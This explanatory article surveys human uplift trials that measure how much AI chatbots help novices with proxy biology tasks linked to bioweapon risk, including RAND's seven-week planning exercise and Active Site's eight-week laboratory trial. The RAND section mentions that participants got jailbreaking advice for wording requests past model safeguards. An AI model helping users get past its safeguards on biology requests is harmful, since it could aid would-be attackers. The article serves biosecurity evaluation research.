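# Human uplift trials that run for weeks or months: measuring AI help with long projects

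## What is a human uplift trial, and what changes when it runs for weeks?

A human uplift trial is an experiment that uses a comparison group to measure how much access to an AI system changes what people achieve. Researchers have run such trials with programmers, law students and people who had never worked in a laboratory. In AI safety, these trials mostly test whether a chatbot built on a large language model could help someone with little expertise make a biological weapon. Nobody can test this directly, so participants work on a proxy project, a harmless or simulated project that demands similar skills.

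For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift trials. They call "uplift" a misnomer because some studies find that people do no better with AI. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them on biology, with a median of 110 participants. Most biology trials have lasted hours or days, but at least one ran for eight weeks, and the longer format changes what the experiment can detect.

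### The basic design

The researchers recruit people and randomly assign each of them to an arm, or group. People in the AI arm use an AI system and usually the internet too. People in the internet-only arm can use search engines, videos and online textbooks, but no AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, describes this as the common arrangement. Both arms receive the same task, and the researchers compare them on an endpoint, an outcome they chose in advance, such as finishing the project to a stated quality before the trial ends.

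*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the eight-week trial, which used this design. Both arms had an equipped laboratory and standard online resources. The AI arm also had chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers blocked AI tools on the other arm's devices and network.

The meaning of a trial's result depends on what the AI is compared with. An AI system that looks powerful compared with no help at all may add little to a search engine, and for misuse the important measure is how much it adds to what anyone can already look up. Some of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed instead gave the comparison group human experts or other software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before AI coding assistants, so even "without AI" needs to be defined.

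Random assignment lets researchers conclude that the AI caused a difference. If they compared novices who chose to use a chatbot with novices who chose not to, the first group might be more ambitious or better with computers, and either trait could explain why more of them succeeded. With random assignment, such traits differ between the groups only by luck, including traits nobody thought to measure. The gap at the end is then the effect of AI access plus luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap luck alone tends to produce. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) even calls random assignment the only credible way to estimate the effect of making AI available, because voluntary users select themselves.

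Randomisation balances the arms only at the start. Over several weeks, some participants leave, and some in the internet-only arm may secretly use a chatbot at home. Either can distort the comparison.

### How to state the size of an effect

In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each arm, 10 succeed without AI and 15 succeed with it. The difference in success rates is five percentage points. The risk ratio, which is the success rate in the AI arm divided by that in the comparison arm, is 1.5.

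Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A rise from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 also has a risk ratio of 1.5, and so does a rise from 40 in 100 to 60 in 100, but the first adds one success per thousand people and the second adds 200. Estimating how many more people could complete a dangerous project therefore requires the difference, or the ratio together with the starting rate. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, says the eight-week trial would make a later finding of, say, 15 percentage points easier to interpret because it supplied a baseline for what novices manage, which had been a major point of disagreement.

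Both figures in the invented trial are fairly uncertain. With 100 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from about four points worse with AI to 14 points better, and the interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.7 to 3.2.

A published multiple may compare odds, which count successes per failure, instead of success rates, which count successes per attempt. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of novices answering biology questions and solving coding problems at a computer, reports adjusted accuracy of approximately 5% without AI and over 17% with it. It also describes the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, although 17 divided by 5 is only 3.4. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, since the confidence interval printed beside it is one for an odds ratio. The rounded percentages give an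 odds ratio of about 3.9. (In the invented trial, the odds ratio is 1.59.) The same result could therefore be reported as a gain of 12 percentage points, as a bit more than three times the accuracy, or as more than four times.

AI can save time without increasing the number of people who succeed. For example, ten people might succeed in each arm, but take five weeks with AI instead of seven. Time saved is hard to measure when most people never finish. Suppose ten people finish without AI and 15 finish with it. If the additional five are slow workers who finished only because AI helped them, an average over finishers alone could make the AI arm look slower. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over everyone, treating people who had not yet succeeded as still working when the trial ended. On one task, keeping a cell culture alive and healthy, the AI arm was about six days faster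 by this measure. More people in that arm also completed the task, so the six days reflect both quicker finishes and additional ones, rather than the time a typical successful participant saved.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to report effects in their original units and state the study period in the claim. If the invented trial had lasted eight weeks, the claim might read, "Among these novices, assignment to AI access raised completion by an estimated five points over eight weeks, compared with internet access alone." The guidelines do not permit researchers to infer that the effect would persist after that.

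### Calendar duration, active hours and session length

Calling a trial "eight weeks long" gives only its calendar duration, which is the time from a participant's first day to the last. It leaves out active hours, the time the participant spends working on the project, and session length, the time they work at a stretch. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that AI companies' published model reports often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week.

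The eight-week trial had 39 four-hour sessions, so each participant worked at most 156 hours, or about four weeks of a full-time job. Participants had no access to the study's tools between sessions, and the rules forbade them to study the subject at home.

A 40-hour trial can be packed into one week or spread over ten. In one week, participants work five eight-hour days and can keep the whole project in mind, but they can't use anything that takes more than four nights to grow, arrive or come back from a testing service. Over ten weeks, they work half a day a week. This gives them time to wait for a result, find that it is bad and start again, but they may also forget what the last session was for. A result from one schedule can't be multiplied or divided to predict the result from the other, and neither schedule resembles ten weeks of full-time work, which would be 400 hours.

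Active hours can also differ between the arms. If people with a chatbot find the work more pleasant and put in longer hours, some of their advantage comes from the extra effort. The 2026 guidelines therefore recommend logging active and idle time for every participant.

### What only a longer trial can show

The first change is that participants have to plan their work. In a one-afternoon study, they usually don't, because the researchers hand them a task to carry out. Hong and colleagues gave participants high-level objectives but no instructions, and had them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Participants could run several tasks in parallel, and one task opened only after they had succeeded at another, so they had to decide what to start while something else was still growing.

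Even brief laboratory work can involve waiting and steps that depend on earlier ones. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure on harmless bacteria. The first two days each ended with an overnight wait, and participants who failed one day's work could not go on to the next. If the test had stopped after the first day, nine of the ten would have counted as successful.

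Small differences in error rates also compound over a long project. Suppose a person has a 90% chance of getting each step right without AI and a 93% chance with it, and one failure ends the project. The chance of completing ten steps is then 35% without AI and 48% with it. For 30 steps, it is 4% without AI and 11% with it, which is more than double. A trial that tested only one step would need thousands of participants to detect the three-point difference. If the AI gives slightly worse advice than a good textbook, that disadvantage compounds in the same way.

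People need time to learn how to use the AI, too. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might show little uplift at first but do well on the same question after six months of learning about these tools. METR also suspects that many participants are slow to learn to get the most from AI. Research on other technologies offers some support for this idea. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), a study of blind people using a navigation robot, cites earlier longitudinal work to warn that early behaviour often differs substantially from settled use. Experience can also lower enthusiasm. In the eight-week trial, participants with AI access became less convinced between week 2 and week 8 that it was helping them, while those in the internet-only arm became more convinced that it would have helped.

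Motivation is harder to measure. A long trial can show whether people with AI keep going after a failure that would make others stop, while a single session offers few chances to observe this. Romero-Severson and colleagues imagine a highly dedicated attacker who has perhaps a 1% chance of giving up after a failed attempt. But trial participants are paid volunteers, and a student on an hourly wage is unlikely to be that persistent.

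The AI can change during a long trial. Two new models became available to the AI arm during the eight weeks. Another of Paskov's interviewees described a publicly available model that began refusing more requests after an update, when the earlier version was no longer available. If everyone in the AI arm gets the change at the same time, the comparison between arms remains fair, but the result applies only to access to a changing set of systems over one particular summer.

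### Why misuse assessment needs long trials

The case for long trials in biosecurity is that a real weapons project would very probably take a novice months. The eight-week trial gives some indirect support for this. Only nine of its 153 participants completed the three core tasks, even though they were given a working laboratory and the materials. The tasks were also harmless stand-ins, separate from one another and in places simplified. Someone working alone would also have to find the equipment and supplies and join the steps into one process, neither of which the trial required.

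A single-session test can therefore underestimate or overestimate how much AI helps. It may miss the AI's main value, which might be in diagnosing a fourth failed attempt or keeping a confused beginner on a workable plan. It may also miss obstacles and so overstate the help. In the eight-week trial, participants in the AI arm submitted their first requests for materials on one task sooner than those in the internet-only arm, but asked for the correct materials at a similar rate. A study that measured only how quickly people started would have counted this as uplift.

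Paskov and colleagues describe a trade-off between realism and control. A study that approximates longer, realistic use runs a greater risk that AI assistance leaks between the arms, while a short, tightly controlled study gives a cleaner causal estimate of something less like real use.

### An early advantage may fade

A longer trial may give the AI more room to matter, but it also gives the comparison group time to catch up. In the ten-step project, if each person can retry any failed step once, success rises to about 90% without AI and 95% with it, and the risk ratio falls from 1.39 to 1.05. This calculation optimistically assumes that people notice their failures and that the second try is as likely to succeed as the first. Even if those assumptions are relaxed, persistence can replace much of the AI's help when retrying is easy.

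The Los Alamos pilot followed that pattern. On the first attempt, one of the five people with only internet access passed all three days, compared with three of the five who also had AI. After a second attempt, three people with only internet access had passed, compared with four with AI. These results are an illustration and cannot count as evidence about AI, because each person in a group of five accounts for 20 percentage points and staff helped those who were stuck.

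Research on persuasion and learning offers a looser parallel. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which a personalised AI dialogue corrected people's misconceptions about psychology. The dialogue initially worked better than either a textbook-style correction or a neutral AI conversation, and the researchers tested everyone again two months later. The reanalysis found that such a lead can change because the comparison group's results change, as well as because the AI's effect wears off. The experiment is only weak evidence about laboratory work, because nobody was carrying out a project and one comparison group also talked to an AI, but it does give a reason to track both arms over time.

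A lead that later disappears can still matter, depending on the attacker. Saving a few weeks makes little difference to someone with unlimited patience who would have succeeded in month six anyway, but it could decide the outcome for someone who might run out of money or get caught in month four. A trial can inform that judgement only if it records the date each participant passed each milestone (a partial result on the way to finishing), as well as the final number of successes.

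## How long have biology uplift studies lasted, and why were most of them short?

Two published biology studies gave participants weeks to work on one project or a linked set of tasks. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran an eight-week laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. In 2023, RAND, an American policy research institute, had teams spend seven weeks planning a biological attack on paper. Neither organisation sold the AI models it tested, so neither had a release date to meet. Anthropic, which sells the models it tests, gave participants in its planning trials two days at most.

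### The published record

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported RAND's exercise. At about the same time, OpenAI published a study with more participants, *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2024). Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Some had only the internet, and others also had a research-only version of GPT-4 with weaker refusals. On a ten-point scale, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI did not find a statistically significant effect.

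Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several two-day planning trials and a small laboratory pilot. The company has since reported more human trials in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. It ran a virology uplift trial for Claude Opus 4.5, and the card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a "Creative Biology Uplift Trial." *Section 2*, an online summary of the card for the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports another virology trial, in which people with the model scored higher on average than people without it.

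In the table, a dash leaves a figure open.

| Study | Participants | Task | Calendar duration | Active hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues (Active Site), 2026 | 153 novices | Five laboratory tasks | Eight weeks | At most 156 each | No significant difference in completing the three core tasks |
| Mouton and colleagues (RAND), 2024 | 12 teams of three, plus three extra teams | Plan an attack on paper | Seven weeks | At most 80 each | No significant difference in the quality of plans |
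| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Scale AI and SecureBio), 2026 | 57 novices | Biology questions and coding problems | Two months for ten people, who did many tasks | Up to 13 per task | Higher accuracy with AI |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues (Los Alamos), 2025 | 10 employees new to laboratory work | One laboratory procedure | About three days per attempt, two attempts allowed | — | First attempt: 1 of 5 succeeded without AI, 3 of 5 with it |
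| Anthropic, planning trials, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Plan on paper how to acquire a weapon | Up to two days | — | Much higher scores with Claude 4 models |
| Anthropic, laboratory pilot, run in 2024 | 8 people | Basic laboratory procedures | Not stated in Anthropic's post | Not stated in Anthropic's post | No sign of uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists and 50 students | Written questions on creating a threat | — | — | Small gains, not statistically significant |
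| Anthropic, virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | — | Virology protocol on paper | — | — | Higher average score with AI |

The two months in the Scale AI and SecureBio row cover separate tasks rather than one long project. Ten participants without a science background worked through many questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 participants, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one task each. The most involved tasks had a 13-hour limit.

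The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has also done laboratory work with human participants. Hong and colleagues cite its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), along with the Los Alamos and Anthropic pilots, as examples of hands-on studies that were short, had ten participants or fewer, or both.

### RAND's seven-week planning exercise

RAND's 12 main teams each had three researchers playing attackers. The suggested mix was a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone used to working with language models. Mouton and colleagues wrote four scenarios, each setting out the attackers' aims and resources. The attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region and a private military company. Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, while the other two also had a chatbot, labelled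 LLM A for one team and LLM B for the other. RAND randomly assigned teams to these conditions and did not disclose which models it used.

The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours, or about 11 hours a week. Chat excerpts in the report are dated from August 16 to September 22, 2023, so the chatbots were in use across more than five weeks. Each team had to submit a detailed written plan, and nobody did laboratory work. Participants worked on a protected network and could use only English-language online sources, excluding the dark web.

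Eight experts graded the plans, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. They used a nine-point scale from 1 (unworkable because of catastrophic flaws) to 9 (no flaws). They scored the plans individually, then met for two days. For each plan, the expert with the lowest score gave reasons, the expert with the highest score replied, the others added anything new, and everyone submitted a final score.

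Mouton and colleagues then combined the biological and operational scores into a single viability score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. This penalises lopsided plans, which is appropriate because an attack needs both the biology and the operations to work. A plan that scores 3 on both gets 3.0, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2, although the ordinary average is 3 in both cases.

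Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, those with LLM A 3.64, and those with LLM B 2.96. Together, the chatbot teams averaged 0.22 points lower than the internet-only teams. If the chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale.

The exercise could easily have missed a moderate effect. Each team submitted one plan, so 36 people produced only 12 data points. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and that detecting 0.22 points would have required a sample ten times larger.

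The chatbots' refusals are another reason to read the result narrowly. The briefing pack included advice on jailbreaking (wording requests to get past a model's safeguards), but LLM A still refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. One team said LLM A "was hard to even use as a research assistant". LLM B answered more readily, but in small pieces that its users had to check. The LLM B team in the first scenario reported getting the information it needed, yet its plan received the lowest score of the 12.

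RAND therefore tested how much the safeguarded chatbots of summer 2023 helped beyond internet access alone. It did not test how much the same models could have helped without their safeguards, which Mouton and colleagues identify as a gap.

Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. RAND added three teams to the third scenario, all with chatbot access. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the three lowest of all 15. The third team was skilled at jailbreaking and scored 5.24, the highest. Chat logs and conversations with the team suggested that this score came from its members' careful reading of the academic literature, with little help from the chatbot.

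The score of 5.24 is probably too high. Because this team started late, only four experts graded its plan, and the plan skipped the two-day meeting that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A deduction of that size would put it behind the best of the main teams, which scored 5.11. In the main comparison, one internet-only team used the first page of its plan to dispute the scenario. There were only four internet-only teams, so one such choice can noticeably change their average.

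RAND learned less from the seven weeks than it might have, because the experts graded only the finished plans. One team with LLM A said that the model "just saves time", but every team had the same deadline, so the grades could not measure time saved. The grades also can't show whether the chatbot teams were ahead in the second week and lost their lead later.

Mouton and colleagues wanted future exercises to include more people and suggested saving time by giving participants background information or an initial idea to develop. This would make the plans easier to compare, but would also remove the early research, where a novice might gain the most from an AI system.

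### Anthropic's shorter trials

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, described Anthropic's trial of its Claude 4 models in *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies. Participants came through two contracting firms, SepalAI and Mercor, and worked in groups of eight to ten. They had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, whose 2024 study had tested a much older model.

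People with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. Anthropic contrasts this with RAND's null result and attributes the difference to better models. Better models probably explain part of it, but Anthropic had also removed the refusals that hampered RAND's participants, and the two studies had different time limits, recruits and grading. Nobody can tell from these results how much of the difference came from the models' abilities.

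The trials still influenced Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stronger protections. Anthropic added them because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* lists the uplift trials as one factor. A company deciding whether to add a precaution can act on a large difference between small groups after two days, even if it can't tell how much that difference would matter over a months-long project.

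Anthropic's laboratory pilot in 2024 had only eight participants. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which left little room for AI to improve the results. Anthropic took this as a hint that practical skill might be less of an obstacle than many had thought, though it acknowledged that the procedures were fairly basic. The company then helped fund the much larger Active Site trial, where the completion rate was low. The pilot had therefore been a poor guide to how novices would do on harder work.

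Anthropic's more recent trials are harder to compare. *Section 2* reports that in the Mythos Preview virology trial, the control group averaged 0.27 out of 1, and people using the model in its most autonomous form averaged 0.68. It also reports an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with the earlier Opus 4.6. Secondary accounts give different scores, but they all report that people with AI did better.

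By September 2026, Anthropic's main uncertainty had shifted from novices to experts. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, still includes human-run biology evaluations. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Testing that second judgment in a human trial would require participants with considerable expertise, who have other demands on their time.

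### What the eight-week trial cost

Luca Righetti, one of the Active Site trial's two senior authors, reported in a post for METR that the trial cost $1.9 million. That is about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants. They attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total, so the trial cost about $84 per participant-hour. This figure is the whole cost of the trial divided by the time participants spent in it, not their hourly pay.

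The trial also needed the dedicated attention of four people for more than a year. Participants were in the laboratory for only eight weeks, so most of the work fell outside that period. This work included designing and testing the tasks, obtaining ethics approval and recruiting participants.

The sessions were also complicated to run. Hong and colleagues used separate spaces for the two arms, with a morning and an afternoon shift. Two coordinators who knew the assignments collected the samples and mixed them before assessment, so that the assessors would not know which arm each sample came from. An independent statistician randomly assigned the participants, and a separate three-member committee decided who had attended enough to count in the per-protocol analysis.

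Righetti compares this with the cost of two sets of biology questions for testing AI models directly. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and gives $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. By these figures, the trial cost nearly five times as much as the Virology Capabilities Test and about two-thirds as much as LAB-Bench.

One objection is that a question set can be reused on every new model, while another trial needs new participants. Righetti answers that much of a benchmark's value lay in showing that AI systems could not beat experts, and that new models now pass most such benchmarks within months. This narrows the difference in cost per year of useful life but does not remove it, because an old question set is still a cheap way to compare models, at least until scores approach the maximum.

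He adds that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so giving participants one more AI model is straightforward. That is true if participants can choose freely among several models, as they could at Active Site. But a trial that compares the effects of two models needs a separate arm for each, and so more participants.

### Release schedules and results that age

According to Righetti, AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its deployment. Anthropic's latest card, dated September 1, gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which is roughly the date of the newest material in their training data. That left Anthropic at most three months for further training and all pre-release testing. An eight-week trial of the finished model would almost certainly have delayed its release.

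A company could start a trial sooner by using an unfinished version of the model. Anthropic saves versions at several points during training, and also makes one without safeguards. But the trial would then test a model that might differ from the one released.

Release schedules are a good explanation for Anthropic's two-day planning trials, and are consistent with both studies of seven weeks or more coming from organisations without a product to launch. They do not explain why Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos, who had no product either, chose a three-day procedure. Their study was a pilot to find out whether anyone could reasonably measure this kind of uplift, and a short task was enough for that.

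There was also less reason to run a long trial before 2025. Righetti notes that while AI models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, companies could use the scores to help rule out danger. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The scores could then no longer help rule out danger, and the question became whether a novice could use the models' knowledge.

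A long trial's results may be out of date by the time it ends. Righetti counted four new frontier models launched during the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues. The AI arm received two of them, GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the last session.

Shortening the eight-week trial would not have produced results much sooner. It began on June 26, 2025, and the results were published on February 18, 2026, about 34 weeks later. If the trial had lasted one week and everything else had taken the same time, the results would have appeared about a fifth sooner. Faster preparation and analysis would save more time. Righetti thinks that teams can now shorten the process without losing rigour, because they learned a great deal from the first trial.

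The baseline from the internet-only arm should stay useful for longer than the AI arm's results, unless ordinary online resources improve a lot.

### Ethics review and secrecy

Both laboratory teams needed a review board's approval before enrolling participants. Active Site also had a biosafety committee, and an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the ethical risks of publication and authorised it. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that US research without federal funding may not require formal review of this kind, but they recommend it anyway, partly to establish the work's legitimacy.

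Approval takes time whether a trial lasts two days or two months, so it helps explain why there are few trials more than why they are short. Length matters more to reviewers if the extra time lets participants do something more realistic. A months-long project that combined steps like those the eight-week trial kept separate would better test whether novices could complete the whole process. It would also come closer to teaching them a dangerous skill, even with harmless materials, so a review board would have good reason to ask for more safeguards.

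Those safeguards take up staff time for as long as the trial runs. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend observing participants at all times, both for safety and to collect data. This is manageable in a three-day study but becomes a large part of the work over six months.

Secrecy also makes each extra week more expensive than it would be in a study of office work. Anthropic gives models without safeguards only to trusted parties, and RAND kept all its research on a protected network. Participants can't take such a model home and use it whenever they have a question, so someone has to provide secure devices and monitor their use.

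It also makes the published record incomplete. Anthropic says that governments have different knowledge of attackers' plans, and it works with government testing bodies in the United States and Britain. Some of these bodies may have run longer trials without publishing them. Sensitive work can still be partly published, however. RAND's researchers used no classified information, and they published their methods and scores but left out the models' names and the prompts that had got past the safeguards.

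### Is the main obstacle staff, money or experts' time?

Righetti argues that a shortage of capable people, especially those who can run complicated operations, holds back new trials more than cost does. He says few people have done this work before, and a larger budget doesn't immediately produce more of them. The eight-week trial supports his view that these trials take a lot of preparation. But once a team has a working laboratory and an approved protocol, it could keep participants for longer without repeating most of that preparation. The staff shortage therefore better explains why there have been few laboratory trials than why most were short.

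A longer trial with novices looks affordable. If Active Site had kept the same schedule for 24 weeks and every cost had tripled, the total would have been $5.7 million. Many costs would not triple, because designing the tasks and recruiting participants happens once. If half the original budget grew with the number of weeks and the other half stayed fixed, the total would be $3.8 million. These rough estimates are about 1.3 to 2 times what LAB-Bench cost. A full-time project would cost much more. Paying 153 people $84 an hour for 40 hours a week over 26 weeks would cost a little over $13 million.

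The smaller amounts seem possible to raise. The eight-week trial had grants from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, and from two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool contributions for later trials, or that government institutes could run them.

Recruiting participants for a 24-week trial may be harder. Active Site required participants to be available for four hours every weekday throughout its eight-week trial. About 81% were undergraduates, and the trial ran from late June to late August, when most American students are on holiday. A 24-week trial would run into term time, so it would need people who could set aside half of each working day for almost six months. They might differ from the students who can take part over a summer.

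Righetti expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success at novel research is hard to define, and dual-use work (research that could be used for good or harm) needs closer oversight. Availability was a problem even in RAND's exercise, which limited each person to 80 hours. Mouton and colleagues report that team members' other deadlines and commitments contributed to differences in how the teams approached the exercise.

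Cost would also matter more here. Suppose an experienced biologist's time costs $150 an hour, an invented but plausible rate. Paying 150 of them for the 148 hours that Active Site's participants averaged would cost about $3.3 million, before any spending on staff or a laboratory. If the trial needed 150 teams of three, paying the 450 experts would cost about $10 million. Extending that trial from eight weeks to 24 would raise the cost to about $30 million.

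Righetti's ranking therefore seems right for another eight-week trial with novices, and probably for a 24-week one. For a long trial with teams of experts, cost is also a serious obstacle, and even a generous funder might not find 450 suitable biologists willing to leave their own research for months. A smaller trial would be affordable but could miss smaller effects. RAND's trial, in which 36 researchers worked in 12 teams for seven weeks, could detect only a difference of about one point or more on a nine-point scale.

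## What did the eight-week laboratory trial find?

Active Site's trial did not find that AI access helped more novices complete the core laboratory work. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm finished all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only arm (6.6%). With so few successes, AI could have helped participants a good deal, or hindered them, without the trial detecting it. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later study of their conversations with the models suggests that wrong advice held many of them back on the remaining task, assembling DNA.

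### What participants had to do

Hong and colleagues modelled the work on reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They chose five harmless tasks that require similar skills. In the warm-up task, participants measured out tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were to keep human cells growing, assemble two specified pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. The last task, which opened in session 23, was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample.

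The primary endpoint, the outcome on which the main conclusion rests, was success at all three core tasks. Active Site explained in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that someone who fails at any one of them would fail to construct a virus.

Half of the participants came from biological sciences, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques. Before random assignment, everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models, including those who then worked without one for the summer. Participants received only goals and pass marks for the tasks, and could attempt each task as often as they liked during the 39 sessions.

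Participants in the AI arm used models without safety classifiers, the filters companies add to block dangerous biology requests, so refusals were less likely to distort the result than in RAND's 2023 exercise.

Participants knew which arm they were in because they could tell whether they had a chatbot. To help keep the assessors from knowing, each participant went by an alliterative nickname in the laboratory, such as "Wise Wolf", and submitted samples under a separate secret code.

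Hong and colleagues also preregistered the trial, recording the primary endpoint and the planned test before participants started. This stops researchers from trying out many outcomes afterwards and reporting the most striking one. They later made three changes. Few people passed the warm-up at first, so they let participants move on with a lower score or after ten days of trying. After the last session, they cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original because they had been able to supply only small amounts of material. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one suited to small counts. They made the last two changes before learning who was in which arm, so they could not have chosen them to favour either arm.

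### Results on each task

The table gives the number of people who met each pass mark. For the separate tasks, the published percentages imply the counts.

| Task | Pass mark | AI arm (77 people) | Internet-only arm (76 people) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | Error and variation of at most 5% | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | Three rounds of growth, with at least 85% of cells alive in the last two | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
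| DNA assembly (core) | Two pieces of DNA that match the targets | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | A set quantity of harmless virus | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | An answer within a factor of two of the true amount | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| **All three core tasks (primary endpoint)** | All three core pass marks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

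The preregistered test checked only whether AI improved success on the primary endpoint. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to AI about three-quarters of the time (P = 0.759).

AI came closest to showing a clear benefit in cell culture. The success rate was almost 14 percentage points higher in the AI arm, just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). People who succeeded with AI typically needed three attempts, compared with four for those who succeeded without it.

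The cell culture result is decent but not conclusive evidence that AI helped. Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately and did not adjust for the extra chances of a lucky result. They argued that an adjustment would be too cautious because each task measures a different skill. Still, if AI had no effect on any of the four tasks and the results were independent, the chance of at least one P value as low as 0.059 would be about one in five.

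DNA assembly was the only task on which the internet-only arm did better, and it largely decided the primary endpoint, which was completing all three core tasks. In the AI arm, 14 people produced the virus but only four completed all three tasks, compared with nine and five in the internet-only arm. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so the ten people in the AI arm who produced the virus but missed the endpoint almost certainly failed at DNA assembly. If three of those ten had succeeded at it, seven people in the AI arm would have met the endpoint, compared with five in the internet-only arm.

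### Why this is not evidence that AI had no effect

The data are consistent with a risk ratio anywhere between 0.24 and 2.62, so AI might have cut a novice's chance of completing the core tasks by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. Success was so rare in both arms that the trial could hardly show a difference between them, a problem known as a floor effect.

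The trial's 95% interval for the effect of AI on the success rate runs from a drop of about ten percentage points to a gain of seven. Forecasters had predicted a gain of 15 points, from 12% without AI to 27% with it, which now looks very unlikely for novices like these using mid-2025 models for eight weeks. But the same forecast implies a risk ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval for that ratio. The success rate without AI was so low that even doubling it would add only about six points.

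The trial therefore shows fairly clearly that very few novices with a chatbot could do this work in a summer. It is still very uncertain whether AI multiplies the small number who could.

There are also hints that AI helped participants make partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of participants who got that far was higher in the AI arm. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but the interval included no effect.

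The most reasonable reading is that AI probably helped novices a little with some of the work, but that the trial was too small to show whether this help made them more likely to finish the core tasks.

### How participants used the AI

People in the AI arm sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, or about six an hour, and spent more time with them than on any single website. They also searched the internet less than people in the other arm. But some participants exchanged almost no text with the models over the eight weeks, while the heaviest user exchanged 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text).

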